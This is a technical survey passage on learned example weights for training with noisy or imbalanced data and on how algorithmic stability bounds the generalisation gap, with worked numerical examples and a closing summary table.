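The method also handled severe class imbalance. Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten fours from nines, using 5,000 images and a trusted set of 10 images. When nines outnumbered fours by 200 to 1, the error rate was about 2 percentage points higher than with less imbalanced data. The usual remedies, such as weighting by inverse class frequency, did much worse.

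### Learning a rule instead of separate weights

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) learns a function that takes an example's loss and returns its weight. The function is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and an output between 0 and 1. At each step, the method makes a trial update with the current weights, adjusts the function to lower the loss on the trusted data, and makes the real update with the new weights.

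The adjustment uses the same dot products. If an example's gradient has a positive dot product with the trusted gradient, the adjustment raises the weight the function gives at that example's loss, and a negative one lowers it. The learned function gave more weight to high-loss examples when classes were imbalanced and less when 40% of the labels were wrong. Previously, people had to choose between these two rules in advance.

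The function gives examples with the same loss the same weight. If a rare example and a mislabelled one both have a loss of 2, and their dot products are 2 and −3, the net effect lowers both weights. *CMW-Net* (2022) partly addresses this by making the function also depend on the class.

### When almost all the weights go to zero

Ren and colleagues recalculate the weights from scratch for each minibatch. Another approach keeps one weight per example throughout training and updates the weights together with the model's parameters. Ivanova and Ablin found that this can drive almost all the weights to zero, so the model learns from only a handful of examples.

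In the version they analyse, each example's score is its influence on the trusted loss, with the sign reversed. A positive score means more weight on the example should lower the trusted loss. Each round multiplies every weight by e^(step size × score) and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose two examples have scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and the step size is 1. If the scores don't change, the first example's weight grows by a factor of e^0.1 relative to the second's each round. After 100 rounds, the first weight has grown about 22,000 times as much as the second, although the examples are almost equally useful.

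Training to convergence after every change of the weights would prevent this. If one example held all the weight, the model would fit it as well as possible, so that example's gradient and score would both be zero. Any example with a positive score would then gain weight. But if the weights change much faster than the parameters, the model barely changes in the meantime and the scores stay nearly constant.

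Ivanova and Ablin prove that, with the parameters frozen, the example weights can generally settle only where the non-zero weights don't outnumber the parameters. In a simulation with five examples and three parameters, most runs ended with a single non-zero weight. The limit doesn't restrict networks with more parameters than examples, and the theory assumes strongly convex losses, so the result doesn't show that large networks must have this problem.

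They tested a linear classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of which had a wrong label chosen at random. Each of the ten labels was then equally likely for any image, so without trusted data the labels carried no information. When the step size for the example weights was between 0.1 and 100 times the step size for the classifier's parameters, the method found the 800 correctly labelled images, and the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on those alone. With much larger ratios, the weight became concentrated on a few images, in some runs on just one, and accuracy fell.

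The proposed remedy is a small step size for the weights, but this is slow. Training with a ratio of 0.1 took about 1,000 times as long as with a ratio of 100. Stopping the weight updates early might also work. In a regression test with two clusters of data, the weights identified the relevant cluster for a few thousand steps before collapsing, and a model trained to convergence with those intermediate weights would have been accurate.

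### Optimising weights with metagradients

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, look many steps ahead rather than one. They start with every example weight at 1 and usually divide training into 10 or 20 segments. After each segment, they calculate the metagradient of the trusted loss through the whole segment and use it to adjust the weights. They repeat this for several runs, resetting the network to its original parameters between runs but keeping the example weights.

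They tested the method on reward models, which developers use to score answers when training chatbots. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to that choice, so a model that always assigns 50% has a loss of 0.693. The training data were about 155,000 choices by users of Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The trusted set had 6,796 pairs in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or automatic checks.

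With equal weights, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had a loss of 0.663 on new pairs from the same technical subjects, barely better than guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. The geometric mean of the probability given to the better answer rose from about 52% to 57%. These models train for only one pass over the data and don't come close to fitting it, so the weights have a lasting effect.

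The weights also made synthetic labels more useful. These labels came from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that agreed with the human choices 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of them to 45,000 human labels with equal weights gave a worse reward model than the human labels alone, but the same combination with learned weights gave the best one.

The outer level can optimise any differentiable measure, including one that makes a poor training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted the reward model's average scores to rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's users did. The rank correlation was 0.54 with ordinary training and 0.33 when they trained directly on a smooth version of this measure. Training with the usual loss, but with example weights chosen to improve the ranking, raised the correlation to 0.63.

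They also give a theoretical case in which learned weights beat fine-tuning. In a linear regression, half the training labels contain an error that depends on an irrelevant feature. Training on all the data makes the model use that feature, and fine-tuning on a fixed number of trusted examples can't correct this. But four trusted examples are enough to choose a good subset of the training data. As the training set grows, the error of a model trained on this subset goes to zero, while the error after fine-tuning doesn't.

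Four examples are enough because predictions in this problem effectively depend on only two coefficients, no matter how many subsets there are. The theorem also assumes that we can compare every subset of a given size, which is impossible in practice, and it doesn't show that metagradients would find the best subset.

### Selecting data for language models by matching gradients

Comparing gradients can also be used to choose which examples to train on at all. *LESS* (2024) does this when fine-tuning a language model for a particular task. According to *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), *LESS* compresses each example's gradient, adjusts for the way Adam scales its steps, and calculates the cosine similarity with the gradient on the target task. Unlike a dot product, cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradients, so the two correctly labelled points in the earlier example would get equal scores.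 *LESS* keeps the top 5% of the data. *DeGMatch* (2026) applies gradient matching to the long worked solutions used to train reasoning models.

Liang and colleagues tested a version of *LESS* that updates its choices during training. On Mistral-7B, it reached 45.2% on MMLU, against 39.4% for training on all the data and 42.9% for weights based only on each example's loss. On Llama-3.2-3B, it reached 45.0%, against 31.9% for all the data and 45.3% for the loss-based weights. Gradient matching therefore beat the loss-based rule, which uses no trusted data, on only one of the two models.

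Keeping too little of the data can seriously harm the model. When Driss and colleagues kept the 10% of Arena pairs that TracIn's gradient comparison ranked highest, the reward model's loss was 1.74, far worse than guessing. With 90% kept, it was 0.64. The better answer was the shorter one in 81% of the pairs in the smaller selection, compared with 40% of all pairs. The model may therefore have learned to prefer short answers, though this audit of the data doesn't prove that length caused the high loss.

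Evidence also supports comparing examples by their gradients. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that when gradients represent the examples, the distance between a selected subset and the target examples strongly predicts how well the fine-tuned model performs.

### Overfitting the trusted set

Driss and colleagues learned one weight per example, fitting about 155,000 weights to a few thousand trusted pairs. When the trusted set was 3,000 pairs with expert-level prompts, the first few updates lowered the loss on new pairs, but later updates raised it while the loss on the trusted pairs kept falling. They used a separate set of 100 examples to decide when to stop.

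Using fewer parameters should also reduce overfitting. Driss and colleagues trained a function with 4,609 parameters that calculates a weight from a numerical summary of the text. It did about as well as separate weights on the technical pairs, but they don't report whether it reduced the overfitting on expert-level prompts.

Learning weights may also need only a small part of the trusted data. Driss and colleagues compared three ways to use the same set of technical pairs: adding them all to the training data, using them all to learn weights, and using 250 to learn weights while training on the rest. The third gave the lowest loss on new pairs at every set size they tried.

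### Short-sighted gradients

A one-step method counts progress in every direction equally, but later training erases progress in steep directions much faster than in flat ones. An example that helps slightly in a flat direction can therefore matter more by the end of training than one that helps a lot in a steep direction.

Driss and colleagues found that differentiating through single steps did significantly worse than differentiating through long segments, and suggested that this may explain some earlier negative results. However, their one-step version keeps its weights from one run to the next, whereas the 2018 method of Ren and colleagues applies new weights to each minibatch immediately. The comparison therefore supports using longer segments in the Driss method but doesn't directly test the Ren method.

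### Cost

Ren and colleagues estimate that their method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Metagradients through long segments take more compute because the method needs several complete runs. With a model of only 0.5 billion parameters and 77,000 human choices, Driss and colleagues' method needed four runs and 58 GPU-hours before it offered a better trade-off between compute and loss than the alternatives.

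Learned weights can be reused. Driss and colleagues learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and applied them unchanged to models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At every size, the weighted model did better than one trained with equal weights. The weighting function they learned on 45,000 human choices also helped when they applied it to all 155,000.

In *LESS*, calculating the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but choosing the examples afterwards took less than a minute. Other methods use less compute by avoiding gradients. *OnceSelect* (2026) reports that selecting examples based on a model's internal representations of the text can remain competitive on very large datasets.

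### What the trusted set leaves out

In the two-parameter example, a correctly labelled point with input (1, −1) and label 1 would get a weight of zero. Its gradient is at right angles to the trusted gradient, so learning from it wouldn't change the prediction for the trusted example. Similarly, if a hospital's trusted scans all come from adults, nothing in the method favours scans that only improve predictions for children, and it will remove any that would make predictions for adults worse.

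Ren and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. When all the training labels were correct, training with learned weights did slightly worse than ordinary training. They attribute this to the trusted set being an imperfect sample of the full data. Driss and colleagues tested their subject-specific weights only on new pairs from the same source as the trusted set, so their results don't show whether the models got worse on other data. *SAFE-DRIFT* is a selection method designed to control such side effects.

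Sometimes the weights generalise beyond the trusted examples. Driss and colleagues repeated the ranking experiment nine times, each time testing on chatbots they had left out when learning the weights. The median rank correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for ordinary training. But the data for the new chatbots came from the same website and the same kind of user comparison as the data for the others.

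The most direct remedy is to include every important kind of case in the trusted set, and this may not take many examples. On CIFAR-10 with background errors, the accuracy of Ren and colleagues' model fell by only about 2 points when they cut the trusted set to 15 images, and adding images beyond 100 didn't improve it. However, CIFAR-10 has only ten known classes, and people can't deliberately include a kind of case they don't know about.

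## What stability under reweighting says about generalisation

Networks usually do better on their training examples than on new ones. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new examples minus the average on training examples. The expected gap equals the expected amount by which training on an example lowers the loss on that same example, so we can bound the gap by working out how much a network changes when one training example changes.

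### The replacement identity

Let S be a training set of n examples drawn independently from one source, and let z′ be a new example from the same source. Let Sᵢ be S with example zᵢ replaced by z′.

1. The expected loss on new data is the expected loss on z′ after training on S.
2. The expected training loss is the expected loss on zᵢ after training on S, averaged over i.
3. Because zᵢ and z′ come from the same source, swapping them doesn't change any expectation. The expected loss on zᵢ after training on S therefore equals the expected loss on z′ after training on Sᵢ.

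Subtracting the training loss from the loss on new data gives

expected gap = average over i of E[loss on z′ after training on S − loss on z′ after training on Sᵢ]

Both losses are for the same example and differ only in whether z′ was used in training. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses this identity to connect a training method's sensitivity to its performance on new data. The identity holds for any model and any loss, but it gives the average gap over possible datasets, not the gap for a particular one.

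Suppose a training set contains four numbers, each independently 0 or 10 with equal probability. We fit θ by minimising the average loss ½(θ − x)², so θ is the mean of the four numbers. Each number has variance 25. The expected loss on a new number is ½(25 + 25/4), or about 15.6. On a training number it is ½(25 − 25/4), or about 9.4, which is lower by 25/4 = 6.25 because each training number pulls the mean towards itself.

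Replacing an example lowers one example weight from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the identity is about complete removals and additions. Influence functions measure the effect of small changes in weight. When a network fits all its data exactly under squared loss, every influence function is zero, but the generalisation gap can still be large.

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff write β for uniform stability, the largest change that removing one example from any dataset can cause in the loss on any point. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. By the identity, the expected gap is also at most 2β.

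They prove that many methods with a penalty on large parameters are stable in this sense. Take a linear model that minimises the average loss plus λ‖θ‖². Suppose the loss is convex and changes by at most 1 when the prediction changes by 1, as the logistic loss does, and that no input is longer than κ. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Each example's gradient has length at most κ, and averaging over n examples reduces its pull on the parameters to at most κ/n.
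2. The penalty has curvature 2λ in every direction, so removing that pull moves the minimum by at most κ/(2λn).
3. This movement changes any prediction by at most κ²/(2λn), and therefore any loss by at most the same amount.

With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, β is at most 0.005 and the expected gap is at most 0.01. Doubling either the penalty or the number of examples halves both bounds.

A guarantee for a single dataset is harder to obtain. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

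gap ≤ 2β + (4nβ + 1) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 95% confidence in the same example, this bound is about 2.5, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. With λ = 1 it falls to about 0.04, but such a strong penalty may prevent the model from fitting the data well. Later researchers proved sharper bounds of this kind, so the original bound is loose partly because of how it was proved.

Uniform stability is also stricter than necessary for bounding the expected gap. An average version, which Bousquet and Elisseeff call hypothesis stability, is enough. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts by a vote among the k training examples closest to the input. Removing a random example can change a given prediction only if that example is one of the k closest. With k = 5 and 10,000 examples, the chance of this is 0.05%. In the worst case, though, removing one example does change the prediction,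 so the classifier has no useful uniform stability when we count only right and wrong answers.

### How example weights loosen the bound

An example with weight 9 pulls on the parameters up to nine times as hard, so removing it can move the minimum up to nine times as far. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, prove this kind of bound for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with a penalty. If no example weight exceeds V, removing one example changes any score by at most Vκ²/(λn). For a particular example, V can be replaced by that example's own weight. (The constant is twice that of the three-step argument.)

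Sadi and colleagues study a system in which people bid for accurate predictions and their bids become example weights. They use the bound to identify the people whose predictions depend on their own bids. Removing an example can change its own prediction from right to wrong only if its score is on the correct side of the decision boundary by no more than its stability bound. As the number of examples, n, grows, the band of such scores narrows in proportion to 1/n and the density of examples grows in proportion to n, so the expected number of examples in the band stays roughly constant. With a nearest-neighbour classifier and noisy labels, however, the total payments needed to keep people honest grow at least in proportion to n.

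The largest weight gives a pessimistic picture if only a few examples have it. Effective sample size summarises all the weights:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. When all n examples have equal weight, it is n. For 900 healthy patients' scans with weight 1 and 100 sick patients' scans with weight 9, it is 1,800²/9,000 = 360. If one example out of 100 has weight 256 and the rest have weight 1, it is about 1.9.

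For the weighted mean, if the weights are chosen independently of the numbers, the gap between the loss on new data and the weighted training loss is exactly the variance divided by the effective sample size, n_eff, instead of n. n_eff also replaces n in the bound for penalised linear models. If we scale the weights to average 1 and weight new examples in the same way, the expected gap is at most κ²/(λn_eff) by the three-step argument. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the weights on the 1,000 scans raise this limit from 0.10 to 0.28.

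Protecting against worst-case weights can reduce the effective sample size. By the same formula, it can fall to n/(1 + 2r) under a chi-square limit of r. Putting all the weight on 1% of the data reduces it to n/100.

Effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can be misleading when the weights don't affect what the network learns. If a network fits all 1,000 scans and ends up the same with weights of 1 and 9 as with equal weights, reweighting hasn't lost any information. The effective sample size of 360 still describes how noisy a weighted average of losses would be on a test set with these weights.

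### Stability of SGD

The bounds so far assume that training reaches the minimum. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) instead analyse SGD after a limited number of steps. They compare two runs with the same seed on datasets that differ in one example. They assume that each step uses one random example and that no gradient is longer than L.

With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs, and the two runs can move apart by up to 2ηL. Otherwise, both runs take a step on the same example. If the loss is convex and the learning rate η is at most 2/C, where C is the highest curvature of any example's loss, this step never moves the runs further apart. Adding up the expected movement gives

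uniform stability ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the learning rates over all steps)

Uniform stability here refers to replacing one example, so this bound also applies to the expected generalisation gap. With L = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, each epoch adds 0.02 to the bound. It reaches 0.2 after 10 epochs and 1 after 50, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. If every example's loss has curvature of at least γ in every direction, the steps also bring the two runs' parameters closer together, and the bound stays at 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts.

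A weight of 9 multiplies both the example's largest possible gradient and its curvature by 9. The higher curvature lowers the learning-rate limit to 2/(9C). Above this limit, even steps on an example that both runs share can push the runs apart. The proof of uniform stability can therefore fail if the optimiser is unstable.

For neural networks, the loss isn't convex, and a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + ηC. As with the derivatives in unrolling, this growth compounds from step to step. Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by lowering the learning rate in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. They also use the fact that the runs remain identical until SGD first draws the example that differs. With a learning rate of at most a/t, the bound after T steps is proportional to

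T^(aC/(aC + 1))/n

The bound depends heavily on the curvature. With 50,000 examples, 100 epochs, a = 1 and L = 1, the full bound is about 0.13 when C = 1 and about 29 when C = 10.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that training quickly helps prevent overfitting. Their analysis also suggests that weight decay helps by counteracting the expansion between runs, and that gradient clipping and dropout help by reducing the effective size of the gradients.

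These bounds usually become useless when the number of training steps far exceeds the number of examples, which is when large networks tend to fit all their data. They also depend on the distance between parameters, but two networks with very different parameters can compute the same function, so a large bound doesn't show that the network's outputs are unstable.

### Minimum-norm networks that fit all their data

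El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* by comparing outputs instead of parameters. They consider bias-free ReLU networks that fit every label, +1 or −1, with the smallest possible sum of squared parameters. They call such a network stable if, with high probability, redrawing one training example changes its output on a new input only slightly.

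They prove that two conditions are enough, provided that the sample is large enough and some network with parameters of limited size fits the data. The early layers must produce a number u that hardly changes when one example is redrawn. The next layer must be close to rank one, which means that it passes on almost nothing except u. If it passes on only u, the proof works as follows:

1. The remaining layers can only multiply u by one constant when it is positive and by another when it is negative.
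2. On training examples, u can't be close to zero, because the later layers would then need large parameters to reach an output of +1 or −1.
3. The networks before and after the change fit the same labels on all the examples they share. Since u is nearly the same in both and isn't close to zero, the constants must be nearly the same too, and so must the outputs.

The constants in the bound can be large. Suppose the network has five layers, the third has rank one, and the data can be fitted by a network whose layers each have norm at most 2. The bound on the change in output is then 2,049 times the bound on the change in u.

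El Harzli and colleagues also show why the second condition matters. In their example, a three-layer network learns from two points, (½, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1/10) with label −1. The minimum-norm network outputs 1 at (½, 0). Replacing (½, 0) with (¼, 0), also labelled +1, raises the output at (½, 0) to 2. The number u doesn't change, because it depends only on the second input, but the next layer also passes on information about the first input.

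This example shows that stable early layers are not enough, but it is weak evidence about larger datasets. The predicted class at (½, 0) is the same before and after the change. A ReLU network without bias terms also cannot fit the label +1 exactly at both (½, 0) and (¼, 0), because doubling its input doubles its output.

It is also uncertain whether ordinary networks meet the conditions. El Harzli and colleagues report experiments that support the idea of stable early layers followed by low-rank ones, but they don't prove that training produces this structure. They also assume that training finds the minimum-norm network, whereas the theory of gradient descent on deep networks guarantees only a solution that meets weaker conditions.

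The two-point example also shows that a network can be unaffected by positive example weights and still be sensitive to replacing an example. The minimum-norm network has to fit every label exactly whatever the positive weights are, so changing them leaves the network the same, but replacing one point doubles an output. The maximum-margin boundary also doesn't depend on positive weights but can move when an example is replaced.

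### Stable methods that predict badly

A method that ignores its data and always predicts "healthy" has perfect uniform stability. Its training loss and its loss on new data are equal in expectation, but it misses every sick patient. Stability limits the gap between these two losses, so it guarantees good performance only if the training loss is also low.

Making a method more stable can lower its loss on new data, but too much stability can raise it. For the four numbers that are each 0 or 10, predicting their mean has a gap of 6.25 and an expected loss of 15.6 on new numbers. Predicting 0.8 times the mean, which is the best multiple, reduces the gap to 5 and the loss to 15. Always predicting 0 reduces the gap to zero but raises the loss to 25.

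Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss counts only right and wrong answers, the uniform stability of a deterministic classifier is either 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the method always returns the same classifier. They therefore use the score instead of the predicted class, and count a correct answer as partly wrong if its score is less than γ. If removing an example changes any score by at most 0.01, this modified loss changes by at most 0.01/γ. A larger γ gives a tighter bound on the generalisation gap but makes a low training loss harder to achieve.

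Stability also doesn't protect against a misleading clue that all the training examples share. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ describes a bird and x₂ describes the background. Every waterbird in the training data has input (1, 3) and label 1, and every landbird has input (−1, −3) and label −1. With squared loss, gradient descent from zero ends at θ = (0.1, 0.3), which fits every example. Changing the example weights doesn't affect this solution if they all stay positive, and neither does removing examples, as long as at least one remains.

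On new data from the same source, the model makes no errors, as the theory predicts. But a waterbird on land has input (1, −3), and the model gives it a score of −0.8, so it predicts "landbird". Training against worst-case weights wouldn't reveal the problem, because every training loss is zero.

The replacement identity assumes that the training examples and new examples come from the same source. If they don't, a bound has to account for the difference. Xu and colleagues give a bound for weighted neural networks that includes a term for how far the training source deviates from the target population. Importance weights can correct for a shortage of photographs of waterbirds on land only if the training set contains some.

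### Random labels

A network can fit its training data without learning anything useful. According to *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023), Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that large networks could perfectly fit randomly assigned labels without learning to generalise. Networks trained on the same data with the correct labels did generalise.

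This result limits what uniform stability can prove. Suppose a training method fits ten equally likely random labels perfectly. Its training error is zero, but its error on new examples is 90%, since no method can predict random labels better than chance. The gap is 0.9 and can be at most 2β, so β must be at least 0.45. Uniform stability has to hold for every dataset, so the same β applies when the labels are correct. The resulting bound on the gap can't be lower than 0.9, even if the real gap is 0.05.

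A useful bound for such networks must therefore depend on the data. Hypothesis stability does, because it averages over the distribution that produced the examples. The minimum-norm theorem also does, because it assumes that a network with parameters of limited size can fit the data. With random labels, the parameters may have to grow with the dataset, which would make the bound useless.

Under some definitions, stability is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) prove in *Almost-Everywhere Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Error* that training stability is necessary and sufficient for learnability in a standard theoretical setting. *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* proves that another form of stability is equivalent to generalising across all parametric losses. Neither result means that a network must have strong uniform stability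 to work well on real data.

### When sensitivity to single examples helps

Some training examples are useful because nothing else in the data can replace them. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) define an example's memorisation score as the probability that a network labels the example correctly when trained with it, minus the probability that it does so when trained without it. If these probabilities are 95% and 15%, the score is 0.8.

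The memorisation score measures how much removing an example lowers the network's accuracy on that example, so it is closely related to the replacement identity. Averaged over all examples, the expected score equals the training accuracy minus the accuracy on new data of a network trained on one fewer example. A network with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy must therefore have an average memorisation score of about 0.25.

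Feldman argued in 2019 that memorisation is necessary when rare kinds of example make up much of the data. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds, each making up 0.01% of the data, and a network can recognise a kind only if it has seen an example of it. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 37% of the rare kinds appear exactly once. A network that fails to memorise these single examples loses about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on new data. It may also have to memorise some mislabelled examples, because a single rare example can look like a mistake.

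To test this idea, Feldman and Zhang needed memorisation scores for every training image. Repeatedly retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they trained each network on a random 70% of the data and compared the networks trained with each image to those trained without it. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 on each of two smaller datasets.

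About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is small, but the highly memorised images included outliers and mislabelled images, which are normally less useful than typical ones. The rare, correctly labelled images among them may therefore matter more than the difference suggests.

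Feldman and Zhang also looked for test images that depended on particular training images. They found 1,298 ImageNet test images, about 2.6% of the test set, for which exactly one memorised training image of the same class raised the chance of a correct prediction by at least 15 percentage points. In most cases, the two images were visibly similar. If each effect were only 15 points, together they would add about 0.4 points to overall accuracy, so this evidence shows that memorisation helps on some rare cases but doesn't show that most accuracy depends on it.

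Arpit and colleagues found that regularisation can make random labels harder for networks to fit without much reducing accuracy on real labels. This is a possible objection, but Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularised networks still memorised many of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that takes less compute. They retrained only the last layer on each subset and kept the earlier layers from a network trained on all the data. This method completely failed to detect memorised examples. A test that removes examples only when training the last layer can therefore make a network seem much less sensitive to them than it is.

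Later studies support the main finding. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks and found that removing the most memorised examples lowered test performance markedly more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of their features. *ResMem* (2023) cites a linear regression setting in which it helps to fit the training data more closely than the label noise would seem to justify.

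*SoK* (2023) argues that equating memorisation with the generalisation gap is outdated, because memorising some examples improves performance on new data. The gap also can't show which examples a network has memorised. Two networks can have the same average memorisation score even if one memorises rare cases and the other memorises wrong labels.

### What each kind of stability proves

| What changes | What stability proves | What it doesn't prove |
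|---|---|---|
| One example weight, by a tiny amount | The derivative at the current weights is small | That removing the example would have little effect |
| All the weights, but none reaches zero | The result doesn't depend on how much each example counts | That the result would survive a removal, or that the gap is small |
| The weights within a set limit, with the parameters fixed | The average training loss can't rise much under those weights | That the loss on new data is low, or that retraining would change little |
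| One example, replaced at random, with the effect measured on its own loss | The expected gap is small for data from the same source | That the error is low, or that the gap is small for a particular dataset |
| One example, removed from any possible dataset | The expected gap is small for every source of data | That the training loss is low, or that the model works on data from another source |
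| A chosen group of examples, removed | The result doesn't depend on that group | That it doesn't depend on another group, or on a clue that all the examples share |
| The parameters, moved slightly away from a solution | Gradient descent stays near the solution | That the solution is insensitive to the training data, or works on new data |
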